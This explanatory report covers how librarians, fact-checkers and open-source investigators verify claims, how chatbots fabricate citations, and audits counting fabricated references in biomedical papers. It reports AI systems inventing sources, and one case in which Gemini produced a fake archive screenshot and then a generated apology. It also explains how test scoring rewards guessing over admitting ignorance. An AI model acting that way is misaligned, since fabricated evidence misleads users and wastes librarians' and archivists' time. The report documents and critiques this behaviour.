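# How reference librarians and fact-checkers are adapting to generative AI

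## How librarians, fact-checkers and open-source investigators check claims

Reference librarians, journalistic fact-checkers and open-source investigators all check claims for a living. Reference librarians help people find books, articles and facts, which includes confirming that a requested work exists. Fact-checkers publish findings on politicians' statements and on rumours that spread online. Open-source investigators, whose field is often called open-source intelligence (OSINT), use publicly available material such as videos, satellite images and public records to establish what happened, often in a war or a disaster. All three professions had established working methods before late 2022, when OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT brought generative AI, software that produces text, pictures and video on request, to a mass public.

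### At the reference desk

A librarian usually starts with a reference interview, asking questions to find out what a person needs and where the request came from. People often begin by asking for something other than what they want to know. The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association, describes how to handle this in a 2022 draft of its *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers*. The librarian lets the user state the need in full, then rephrases it and asks whether that is right. The librarian asks open questions first ("Please tell me more about your topic"), then narrower ones, such as where the user has already looked or whether a book or an article would serve better. Before searching, the librarian checks the request for misspellings and factual errors. Afterwards, the librarian goes over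 the search with the user so that they can repeat it alone.

When a user wants a particular work and already has its author, title or other details, the librarian runs a known-item search. According to Hjørland (2025), in *Known Item Search*, a surname and a few title words are usually enough to find the work in the library's catalogue. A full reference contains more details than a search needs (year, journal, volume, first page and often a DOI, a permanent identifier for an article), so if one combination fails, another will probably work. Hjørland cites a study of public library catalogues in which 88 percent of people doing known-item searches succeeded.

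Hjørland gives four possible reasons for a failed search: the user's reference contains an error, the catalogue contains an error, the library does not have the work, or the work does not exist. The librarian then tries a larger catalogue, such as WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. If the work is listed there, the library can borrow it for the user from another library through interlibrary loan. If the work is still hard to find, the librarian searches on each detail of the reference separately, which is tedious but necessary because any of the details could be wrong. Large libraries used to train staff to do this by working through national bibliographies with a fixed procedure. Most libraries have since dropped the formal procedure.

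Librarians once rarely had to consider that a requested work might not exist. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, recalled that before ChatGPT she was fairly certain any citation a user sent in existed somewhere, however hard it was to get. The usual problem was a typo or a bad memory. In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), Rebecca Schneider describes working out that a reader who requested "Chicago in Black and White" wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*.

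The same assumption explains how thoroughly librarians would search. Schneider and a colleague looked for a journal article from the 1970s that turned out not to exist. They searched the journal in print and online, then the article database JSTOR, then WorldCat, and then the endnotes of the named author's other books and printed indexes that Schneider had not used since library school. They had little reason to stop, because the journal was real, the issue and date matched, and the named author was a noted legal historian.

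Librarians call such references ghosts, and they occurred before chatbots. Hjørland's example is a much-cited paper attributed to the information scientist Gerard Salton, who never wrote it. But a person had to make the mistake or invent the reference, and other people then had to copy it, so it was reasonable to trust a complete citation.

### A fact-check from start to finish

Fact-checkers see far more claims than they can check, so they first choose which ones to work on. Check-worthiness is how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's time, given its reach, possible harm and verifiability. Computer scientists who build tools for this work have used a looser test. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) repeats an earlier definition under which a claim is check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*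 (2021) describes how working fact-checkers weigh the harm a misleading claim could do, for instance to health or to an election, against the effort of checking it.

At Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, staff decide together in the morning which claims to check. An editor there, quoted in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), cited advice to inject bleach against coronavirus as an example of potentially very high harm. Staff may return to a claim they passed over if it later starts to look more dangerous.

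Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, interviewed nine fact-checkers at five organisations in Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Poland. None of the organisations had general guidelines for choosing which claims to check. Staff judged a claim's likely effect on society by intuition and treated its popularity as only one factor. The absence of a fact-check is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, because fact-checkers may not have had time to check it.

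After choosing a claim, the checker asks the speaker for evidence. *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) lists this first among the seven steps that the American site PolitiFact follows. If a viral image has no identifiable speaker, the checker reads the fine print for a source. The American site FactCheck.org places the burden of proof on whoever made the claim, according to its *Our Process*. If the evidence holds up, the staff drop the item, since they see their job as reducing deception. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means that readers can't tell from the published articles how often a politician tells the truth.

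If the speaker provides too little evidence, or none, the checker starts researching. Holan advises looking for earlier fact-checks of the claim first, then running basic and advanced web searches, then searching databases that search engines do not reach. The aim is to find a primary source, either the original record or the body that produced it. FactCheck.org goes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics for claims about employment and to the House Clerk's roll call for claims about votes in the House of Representatives. The Central European fact-checkers whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed used news reports for background and did not treat Wikipedia as a credible source. Their rule against second-hand sources had one large exception, which was fact-checks by other organisations.

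Checkers assess an unfamiliar website by lateral reading, which means leaving the site to see what independent sources say about it. They open new browser tabs to look up who runs the site and what others have found out about them, and spend little time on the site's description of itself. The name comes from a Stanford experiment that compared fact-checkers with historians and students. Librarians teach the technique too, and Schneider calls it a personal favourite.

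PolitiFact's reporters consult experts when the material is technical or easy to misread. Experts can also be stubborn, as Holan concedes, so the reporters ask each one to name someone they respect who might disagree. The last item on Holan's checklist is to pause and ask what the reporter has missed.

Other people then review the draft. At FactCheck.org, a line editor looks for missing context and unclear wording, a copy editor corrects style and grammar, and a fact-checker compares every statement with the evidence, word by word. The director of the policy centre that runs the site also reads it, so in most cases four people who took no part in the reporting review an article before it appears. Smaller organisations cannot afford this many reviewers, but those in the Central European study had at least one editor look at each piece.

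The published article links to its sources, and many organisations also link to archived copies because web pages change. When new information materially alters a story, FactCheck.org's editors revise it and add a dated note explaining what they changed and why.

Much of this routine is also a condition of membership in the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation. The network launched its *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* in September 2016. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* now sets out the five promises that signatories make, which are to be non-partisan and fair, to be open about their sources, about their funding and organisation, and about their methods, and to correct mistakes honestly. Independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria, and organisations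 cannot join if a state or party controls their editorial work. For the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, 141 organisations in 71 countries answered a survey. They were 77.5 percent of the signatories, so the whole network had about 180.

The most demanding rule in the promise about sources is that others must be able to replicate a check. Signatories identify the source of all significant evidence, with links where they exist, in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work, though they may hold back details that would endanger a source. They also test each key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant. A reader who distrusts the organisation can therefore see whether the conclusion holds. Replication does not show whether the organisation chose its claims fairly, because two teams could replicate each other's findings and still disagree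 about which politicians to check. The IFCN addresses this with other criteria, under which signatories choose claims by reach and importance, publish a statement of how they choose, and do not concentrate unduly on one side.

### An open-source investigation

Long before image generators existed, misleading videos were often genuine footage of something else, such as an old explosion with a new caption. Investigators look for an item's provenance, the documented history of who made it, when, and how it reached them. Material from social media usually lacks most of that history, so investigators have to rebuild it.

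The investigator first looks for the earliest copy of the clip, searching several platforms with words from the captions in the relevant languages and working backwards through the dates. The person who first posted it may have filmed it and may still have the original file. Even if that person never replies, the investigator knows that the event cannot have happened after the date of the oldest copy. A clip of "last night's attack" that was already online three years ago cannot show that attack.

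Reverse image search helps investigators check pictures faster. The investigator submits a picture, and a service such as Google or TinEye returns pages that carry the same image or similar ones. For video, the InVID tool breaks the clip into still frames, which the investigator can search one by one. A match can settle a claim in a minute, but a failed search proves little, since the picture may be new, someone may have cropped or mirrored it, or the search engine may never have indexed the page it appears on.

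Geolocation means working out where a picture or video was taken by matching what it shows to maps and other images. The language on a shop sign, a number plate or the markings on a road can narrow the search to a country or a region. The investigator then compares fixed features with satellite images and street-level photographs. An arrangement of several features, such as a church tower to the left of two chimneys with a bend in the river behind them, may match only one place, while a church tower on its own matches thousands.

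Investigators can use shadows to work out when an image was taken, which they call chronolocation. On level ground, the height of an object divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. The shadow's direction on a map gives the sun's compass bearing. At a known place, the sun reaches that exact position on at most two dates a year, at one time of day on each. Measurements from a photograph taken at an angle are rarely precise enough to identify those dates, so investigators more often use shadows to test a claimed time. They can also check a claimed date against weather records. If a video shows a wet street but the nearest weather station recorded a dry week, the claimed date is doubtful. A dry street that matches the records does little to confirm the date, because it would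 fit many other days.

Careful investigators also save material as soon as they find it, before analyzing it, because people delete posts and platforms remove them, sometimes within hours. They download the file, store a copy of the page in a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and note the address and the time.

In a November 2025 talk, *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat described reverse image search, geolocation and chronolocation as the core of open-source investigation. Bellingcat, an investigative group, helped make these techniques familiar, notably through its inquiry into Russian involvement in the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Investigators look for separate pieces of public material that agree, rather than relying on a single match, and they publish their steps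 so that others can repeat them, much as the IFCN asks fact-checkers to do. In Fiorella's account, material that nobody can verify does not count as evidence.

### Why language models invent sources

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns the patterns of a huge body of text and writes by producing a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. The form of a citation is easy to learn because millions of citations look alike. But whether a certain author published a certain article in a certain volume follows no pattern, and the training text may contain that fact once or never. The model may then produce a plausible falsehood, which the field calls a "hallucination". According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first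 stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to hold back, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so training for high scores favours guessing.

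Web search helps because it gives the model real records, so it can copy a title instead of reconstructing it. But the model still composes the answer and can garble a name or number from the search results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out. In the tests reported in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models with real search results to draw on still fabricated between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses they gave. Theorists disagree about whether the problem can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues are right to reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise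 said "I don't know", but few people would pay for a program that limited.

Citations from a model can be wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of error can miss another. A fabricated citation is a correctly formatted reference to a work that does not exist. ChatGPT-4o gave Hjørland a reference to an article by Kenneth M. Sayre on "the Neglected MacKay-McCulloch Exchange", in the journal *Kybernetes*, volume 38, number 9, 2009, pages 1539 to 1555. The journal is real and the volume fits the year, but the article is not on those pages and a web search for its subtitle found nothing. When Hjørland pointed out the error, the chatbot gave the same reference with a different issue number, which was also wrong.

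In other cases the cited work is real but the details are wrong. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in references missing from biomedical texts. One model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and cardiovascular disease, but with the number of an orthodontics paper in PubMed, the main American index of medical research. A librarian who looked up only the number might conclude that the study didn't exist, while a search for the title would find it.

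An unsupported citation is a reference to a real work that does not back up the statement attached to it. Sayre's *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind* is a real book, but it does not contain the information about MacKay that Hjørland wanted. A citation to the book for that information would pass every catalogue check, so someone would have to read the book to find the error. Topaz and colleagues did not test for this kind of error, which they say takes expert review.

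That kind of reading is slow, and AI systems produce text much faster than people can read it. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI output with limited effort when it is too large or too difficult to check in full.

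## Reports from reference desks: requests for works that do not exist

Leo Lo recalls in the University of Virginia's *Q&A* that students began asking for nonexistent books and articles in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Lo now runs that university's library but was working at another institution at the time. In March 2023, librarians at Illinois Tech in Chicago offered, in *Suspect a Citation or Reference May Be Fictional?*, to check any doubtful reference and find out whether a dead link had ever worked.

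Not everyone who asks for a fabricated work has used a chatbot. One library patron had apparently just believed a web page. Schneider, writing for the Library of Virginia, described a long search for the 1970s journal article this patron wanted. The only place that cited it was a 300-word history post on a news aggregator site. The post's repetitive wording and seemingly unconnected last paragraph reminded Schneider of samples of ChatGPT's writing, and only one of its three scholarly sources was real. Style alone is poor evidence that a machine wrote something, but the two nonexistent sources made the case much stronger. Schneider regretted not having read the post carefully at the start.

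### The summer reading list of 2025

In mid-May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried "Heat Index", a special section of summer features that included a list of recommended books. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* broke the story. The list credited real novelists with books they had not written, such as *Tidewater*, supposedly Isabel Allende's first climate novel. Ten of the 15 books did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*.

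The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI for research and not checking what it produced. King Features, the syndicator that had supplied the section to both papers, fired him, according to *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025). The *Inquirer*'s publisher said that the newsroom had no part in creating the section. Bauder found it unclear who at King Features should have edited Buscaglia's work. One search per title would have exposed most of the invented books, but each organisation in the chain seems to have relied on the one before it to check.

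Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that people had been asking for nonexistent books since late 2022 and that the problem worsened over the summer of 2025, when patrons wanted the titles on the list. He also gets similar requests for other media that AI features have invented, according to a longer extract from the interview in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*.

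This case has the clearest cause of any that librarians have described, because several people asked for the same false titles after a known publication date. Chatbots rarely produce that pattern by themselves. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which 13 health sciences librarians gave identical requests to six AI tools. A fabricated citation usually appeared only once, even when another librarian typed the same words. Two patrons who want the same nonexistent book have therefore probably read the same article or post, and would truthfully answer "no" if a librarian asked whether ChatGPT had suggested it.

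### Accounts of a growing problem

The most quoted number comes from the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 percent of its emailed reference questions, as Vergano reported in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* in December 2025. This is the share of questions that staff think a chatbot wrote, not the share that concern nonexistent works. Only some of the chatbot-written questions contain fabricated citations; someone might use a chatbot to tidy up a question about a real land deed. The figure covers only emails to one library, and Vergano does not explain how the staff arrived at it. Gizmodo and Futurism both repeated the estimate, so their articles are not independent evidence for it.

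In a 2026 post for the Library of Virginia, Barry Trott, a consultant there, wrote that its librarians receive more and more emailed questions that appear to come from AI tools, often with citations to historical documents that the library supposedly holds. Trott also thought that outright falsehoods might be less common than in the early days of chatbots. Both can be true, because if chatbots fabricate half as many references per answer but three times as many people ask them for references, libraries will still see 50% more fabrications than before.

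Archives face a similar problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians use heavily, published a warning in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* describes invented catalogue numbers and document descriptions, and references to online platforms that have never existed. Chatbots can decline to answer, though their training favours guessing, so the ICRC overstates the problem when it says that a chatbot cannot indicate that no information exists.

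Family historians have had the same problem. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My 'methodology' was a series of errors* reports that Google's Gemini told a user about a probate record at the UK National Archives for a Francis Beaton of Mudford, with details of the "quire", or bundle of leaves, that held it. When the user asked for a picture, Gemini produced a fake screenshot of a search result with misspellings such as "The Arrchives". It then generated an apology explaining why it had done this. The apology is also generated text, so it is a poor guide to what happened inside the system, but the misspelt screenshot is solid evidence of a fabrication.

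Marcyk, of Michigan State, told WKAR in January 2026 that fabricated references had become harder to spot as chatbots got better at sounding plausible. Marcyk also noticed that some people now arrive with an answer and ask a librarian to verify it. That can make the reference interview harder, because a patron who already has an answer may see no reason to explain the original question.

In *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, Ojala (2026) writes that she expected requests for nonexistent articles to fall as more people learned that chatbots invent articles, but the requests kept coming. In Hagley Museum and Library's *AI for Archival Research?* (2026), a member of the reference department reports a sharp increase in questions written with chatbots. Maguire writes in *What is an AI hallucination?* that San Diego State University's library often sees students looking for works that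 do not exist.

By contrast, the librarian Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that ghost references no longer seem to be a serious issue at Tay's own institution, and notes that most modern AI systems search the web instead of relying on memory. Tay adds that other librarians still describe a huge problem.

Accounts like these can't settle that disagreement. None of these librarians gives the total number of requests their desk received, which is needed to calculate a rate, or counts taken the same way over several months, which are needed to show a trend. Librarians who have had a bad week have more reason to write about it than those who haven't, and journalists look for libraries that have the problem. Librarians have also learned what to look for, so they may now attribute to a chatbot a request that they would have attributed to a bad memory in 2021. This alone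 would make the number of chatbot inventions seem to rise.

It is also hard to tell which requests came from AI, because ghost references are older than chatbots. Ojala gives the example of O. Uplavici, a nonexistent author whom scholars cited for decades. In 1887 the Czech physician Jaroslav Hlava published a paper on dysentery, and someone who could not read Czech mistook its title for the author's name. The error lasted until 1938. Gizmodo gives a more recent example, an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" that was only filler text. In 2017 a professor at Middlesex University found at least 400 papers that cited it. Patrons can now also copy references invented by chatbots from papers in respectable journals. In 2026 Retraction Watch reported on one such paper, in which a reader found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

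*When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* (Jinio and Lastimosa, 2026) is the only study based on librarians' own stories, and it is small. Jinio and Lastimosa started discussion threads on Reddit in April 2026, analysed 19 comments from library workers, and presented the results that August at the congress of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA). They sorted the comments into four themes: reference work as verification and repair, changes to workflow, trust and authority, and library workers' own selective use of AI. Their main conclusion is that AI leads librarians to spend more of their time checking and correcting plausible errors.

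The commenters worked in academic, public, science and archival settings, so the problem is not limited to universities. But there were only 19 of them, and they chose to answer a thread about AI, so their comments can't be used to estimate how much time the average librarian loses. Jinio and Lastimosa also conclude that AI is not replacing librarians. That may be right, but comments from people who still work in libraries are poor evidence for it, because they leave out anyone who has been replaced.

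### Inside a fabricated citation

College and university librarians in British Columbia answer students' questions through a chat service called AskAway. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References* reproduces a reference for which a patron wanted the full text: "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework", by Nikitah Okembe-RA Imani, in the *Journal of African American Studies*, volume 13, number 2, June 2009, pages 133 to 147.

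The journal, volume and issue all exist, and Imani is a real scholar, but no article matches all these details. A librarian who checked each detail separately would confirm them all without learning whether Imani published this article in that issue. Separate checks used to be enough because people who misremember a reference usually make a mistake that a librarian can catch in a catalogue, such as giving a year in which the journal did not appear.

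The title persuades patrons more than any other part of a fabricated citation. In Truxal Library's *ChatGPT Makes Stuff Up*, librarians at Anne Arundel Community College in Maryland point out that a fabricated title often repeats the wording of the patron's prompt, so it seems to answer the question exactly. Judging by title, Ettien and colleagues found that all the fabricated citations they received looked relevant, while some of the real articles were off topic. A list on which every title fits perfectly therefore deserves slightly more suspicion than one with a few off-topic titles.

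AskAway's guide is undated, but it mentions Bard, the former name of Google's Gemini, so it describes early chatbots, many of which wrote references without searching for anything. Its example still applies because newer systems make the same kind of error. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 test in neurocritical care, more than one citation in four matched no real publication. One of the Truxal librarians' clues is less reliable now. They treat a very recent publication date as suspicious because a model's training data has a cutoff date, but a chatbot that searches the web can find an article from last week.

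### Checking a suspect reference

No single library has published the whole procedure that follows. It combines steps that several librarians and researchers describe, roughly in order of cost.

The librarian starts by searching for the exact title, in quotation marks, in an ordinary search engine. AskAway advises doing this before opening any library system, to avoid spending time trying to borrow a work that does not exist. In a discussion that Ojala describes, medical librarians also recommended Google Scholar to one another. But Tay explains that when Scholar finds a reference in a bibliography and cannot match it to a document, it creates a record marked [CITATION]. A fabricated article can therefore appear in the results and look real because one author has cited it. The librarian should keep searching until they find the text, or at least the publisher's page for it.

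A matching title does not prove that a reference is correct. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 30 suspect references in computing education papers and found that 17 attached a real title to wrong details. All 17 had at least some invented author names. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) therefore separates whether a work exists from whether its authors, year, journal and pages match the record. The third question is whether the work supports the claim.

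The librarian next checks the journal's own contents page. For the Imani reference, the librarian would open volume 13, number 2 and see what is on pages 133 to 147. This is probably the best single check for an article, because a contents page is meant to list everything in the issue. If the article isn't there, the citation is wrong as written, but the author may have published it a year later or in another journal, so the librarian also looks at neighbouring issues.

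If the reference includes a DOI, the librarian follows it. A dead DOI may be invented or mistyped. A DOI that opens a different article is more suspicious, and the Truxal librarians list it as a sign of a fabricated citation. It isn't proof, though, because models also attach wrong DOIs to real studies.

The next place to check is the author's list of publications, on a university page or a personal site. These lists are often out of date, so an article's absence from one is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than its absence from a contents page. A living author can sometimes confirm whether a work is real. Min Jin Lee, whom the summer reading list credited with a novel called *Nightshade Market*, wrote on X that no such book existed or ever would.

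Librarians check for books in a union catalogue such as WorldCat. Kristan searches the local catalogue by title first, then WorldCat, and becomes suspicious if neither lists the book. He makes exceptions for works that libraries seldom catalogue, such as zines and broadcasts. He may also find the title on Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, where people sell books that AI wrote. Such a book exists, whatever its quality, and the patron can buy it.

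At some point the librarian asks where the reference came from. AskAway suggests the wording "Can you tell me more about how you found out about this resource?" Its guide warns that "Did you get this from ChatGPT?" may sound accusatory and make the patron defensive. The open question also gets more information, because it would bring up a newspaper list or a history website, which the ChatGPT question would miss. Although the question appears late in this sequence, a librarian in contact with the patron should probably ask it first, because it takes ten seconds and would have saved Schneider hours.

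Librarians then need to limit the search. Sarah Falls, the Library of Virginia's chief of researcher engagement, told Vergano that the library would ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose when one came from AI, and would probably tell them that staff can spend only so much time on verification. She did not say how much. With a limit, librarians will give up on some works that are real but obscure. Ali and Elawady recommend that a person review references that fail an automated check, rather than rejecting them outright, because indexes have gaps. A librarian who stops early should tell the patron where they searched and that they found nothing, without claiming that the work does not exist.

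Finally, the librarian helps the patron find real sources. AskAway suggests acknowledging the patron's frustration, then starting an ordinary reference interview, with help on databases and search terms. The fabricated title is useful because it fairly describes what the patron hoped to read. If someone asked for Imani's article, the librarian can look for scholarship on the African American dream.

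### Why absence is hard to prove

A librarian can prove that a work exists by finding it, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how complete the catalogues are.

Suppose a library receives 200 requests for articles it cannot immediately identify, and half of the articles are real. Two independent catalogues each list 90 percent of real articles. Searching the first finds 90 of the 100 real ones, and searching the second finds nine of the remaining ten. That leaves one real article among 100 fabricated ones, so an article missing from both catalogues has a 1 in 101 chance of existing, or about 1 percent, and most librarians would stop searching at that point.

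For letters and other unpublished documents, the librarian searches finding aids, the guides that archivists write to their collections, which often describe a box or folder rather than each sheet of paper in it. If each of two finding aids would list a real document only 30 percent of the time, the first finds 30 of the 100 real documents and the second finds 21 of the other 70. That leaves 49 real documents among the 149 requests not found, so after the same amount of work, there is still about a 33 percent chance that a missing document exists. Getting down to 1 percent would take 13 such finding aids, and no archive has 13 independent guides to the same papers. This arithmetic supports what Falls told Vergano, that proving the absence of a unique record is "much harder" for the staff.

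The result also depends on how likely the librarian initially thinks the work is to exist, so the table repeats the calculation for works that seem almost certain to exist and for works that seem doubtful.

| Chance that the work exists, before searching | After two empty catalogues (each lists 90 percent) | After two empty finding aids (each lists 30 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 50 percent | 98 percent |
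| 50 percent | 1 percent | 33 percent |
| 20 percent | under 1 percent | 11 percent |

The top row roughly describes a librarian's position before ChatGPT. After two empty searches, the odds that the work existed would still have been even, so it made sense to keep looking. The bottom row might describe a reference that the patron admits came from a chatbot. An archivist can therefore learn as much by asking where a reference came from as by running several more searches.

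A second catalogue helps less in practice than in these figures, because real catalogues share gaps. Libraries copy records from one another, and a small regional journal missing from one index is likely to be missing from the next. If the second catalogue copied everything from the first, searching it adds nothing, and ten of the 110 remaining articles are real, which is 9 percent instead of 1. The same copying between finding aids would leave 41 percent instead of 33. Two sources of different kinds, such as a journal's contents page and an author's own list, are more useful than two catalogues that draw on the same records.

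Ettien and colleagues had to settle for counting a citation as a hallucination if they found no match in PubMed, the journal or a web search. Because PubMed indexes medical articles thoroughly, this rule will rarely label a real one as fake, but an archivist who applied it to private letters would be wrong much more often.

### Patrons who believe the chatbot

Some patrons do not accept the librarian's answer. Alison Macrina, who directs an American group called the Library Freedom Project, described early results from its survey of librarians to 404 Media while the survey was still under way. Librarians reported patrons who grew defensive about a chatbot's recommendations and who treated librarians in reference chats like robots. Macrina had the impression that people increasingly trust their preferred AI tool, in some cases more than the librarian.

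Gizmodo also credits Falls with suggesting that people do not believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist, but Vergano's article, which Gizmodo gives as its source for the interview, contains no such remark. The ICRC's notice is better evidence of this disbelief, though indirect. In it, the archivists write that a reference nobody can find "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information", and they list other explanations, such as an incomplete citation or a document that another institution holds. Presumably they wrote this because some people had suspected them of withholding records.

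These accounts come from librarians, who are less likely to remember the patrons who simply accept that a work doesn't exist. The patrons' trust is also less foolish than it may seem. Some patrons tell AskAway's staff that a chatbot supplied the reference and assume that someone with better search skills can find the work, which was once a sensible assumption about any citation that was hard to trace.

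Marcyk tells the patron where she would expect to find the article if it were real, and that she does not see it there. She does not claim that this proves the article does not exist. The patron can check the journal's contents page for themselves. An archivist has no such page to show for a letter, so a patron who suspects the archive of hiding one has only the archivist's word that it isn't there.

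## Counts of fabricated references and of AI-made fakes

Librarians who describe requests for nonexistent works rarely know how many they received, or out of what total. Counts of documents provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers have checked the references in millions of published papers against databases, and fact-checkers have counted how many of the checks in archives involved AI. Both counts rise steeply between 2023 and 2026. The reference counts are easier to interpret because a computer can go through every paper in a collection, while an archive of fact-checks contains only what somebody chose to check.

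### The Lancet audit

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. They studied the Open Access subset of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the study covered 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier such as a PubMed number.

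For each reference, a program looked up the record under its identifier and compared it with the reference as printed. If the two disagreed, the program searched for the printed title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two large indexes of scholarly works, Crossref and OpenAlex. If the title turned up, the team recorded a reference error, as it would for the real study of fat tissue that a model cited with the number of an orthodontics paper. If none of the four had the title, the team counted the reference as fabricated. The team also used AI to separate fabrications from differences of format, such as an abbreviated title.

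An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406. This is apparently a slip, since Practical Neurology and the lead author's university both give 4,046.

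That is a tenfold rise in the share of papers affected. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports a rise of more than twelvefold, but in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. This number grew faster because the average affected paper went from about 1.1 fabricated references to 1.6. Most affected papers, 91 percent, had only one or two, but one urology paper had 18 fabricated references out of 30, all closely matched to its narrow surgical subject.

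The sharp increase began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The team attributes the delay to publication time, usually 100 to 200 days from submission, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. That accounts for at most seven months of the delay. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a similar delay in other archives and suggest that the tools changed in the meantime, as chatbots gained web search and AI research assistants began to supply citations automatically. Researchers also needed time to adopt the tools and write their papers.

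Topaz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. They also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale) as possible causes. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in the same surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on topics as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. These explanations overlap with AI use, since a paper mill can use a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that AI is involved. On arXiv, a large archive of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), manuscripts with more of the verbal habits of AI-written text also had more references that nobody could trace.

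### What the audit would miss

Retraction Watch's headline refers to papers indexed in PubMed, but the team studied only papers in the open-access archive. The sample therefore excluded the many PubMed papers that are behind a paywall.

The team also left out the 28.5 million references that had no identifier, 23 percent of the total. This exclusion matters more than the percentage suggests, because an invented article has no PubMed number of its own and could enter the audit only if a person or software had given it another article's number. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article argued that the most blatant fabrications are therefore probably among the excluded references. The commenter's example was a 2025 paper in a materials science journal, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine references that looked invented, some of them credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

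The authors also don't know how many fabrications they missed among the references they checked. They validated their method on 500 records, which let them estimate precision (the share of flagged references that are fabricated) but not recall (the share of fabricated references that they flagged). Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

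Zhao and colleagues used a different method and got a far higher number. They took 111 million references from four archives, including a tenth of recent PubMed Central papers, and searched for every title, whether or not the reference had an identifier. Even in 2020, a small share of titles matched nothing, because of misprints or because the indexes did not list the work. That share stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed. They treated the earlier share as ordinary error and attributed only the excess to AI. If 10 references in 1,000 had always gone unmatched and 13 now do, they would attribute three to AI.

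| Archive | Main subjects | Estimated share of references that AI fabricated, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91 percent |
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39 percent |
| PubMed Central | biomedicine | 0.27 percent |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21 percent |

For PubMed Central this comes to 8,140 fabricated references in one month, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. The papers in the sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 percent is roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* figure for late 2025 is 51 per 10,000 papers.

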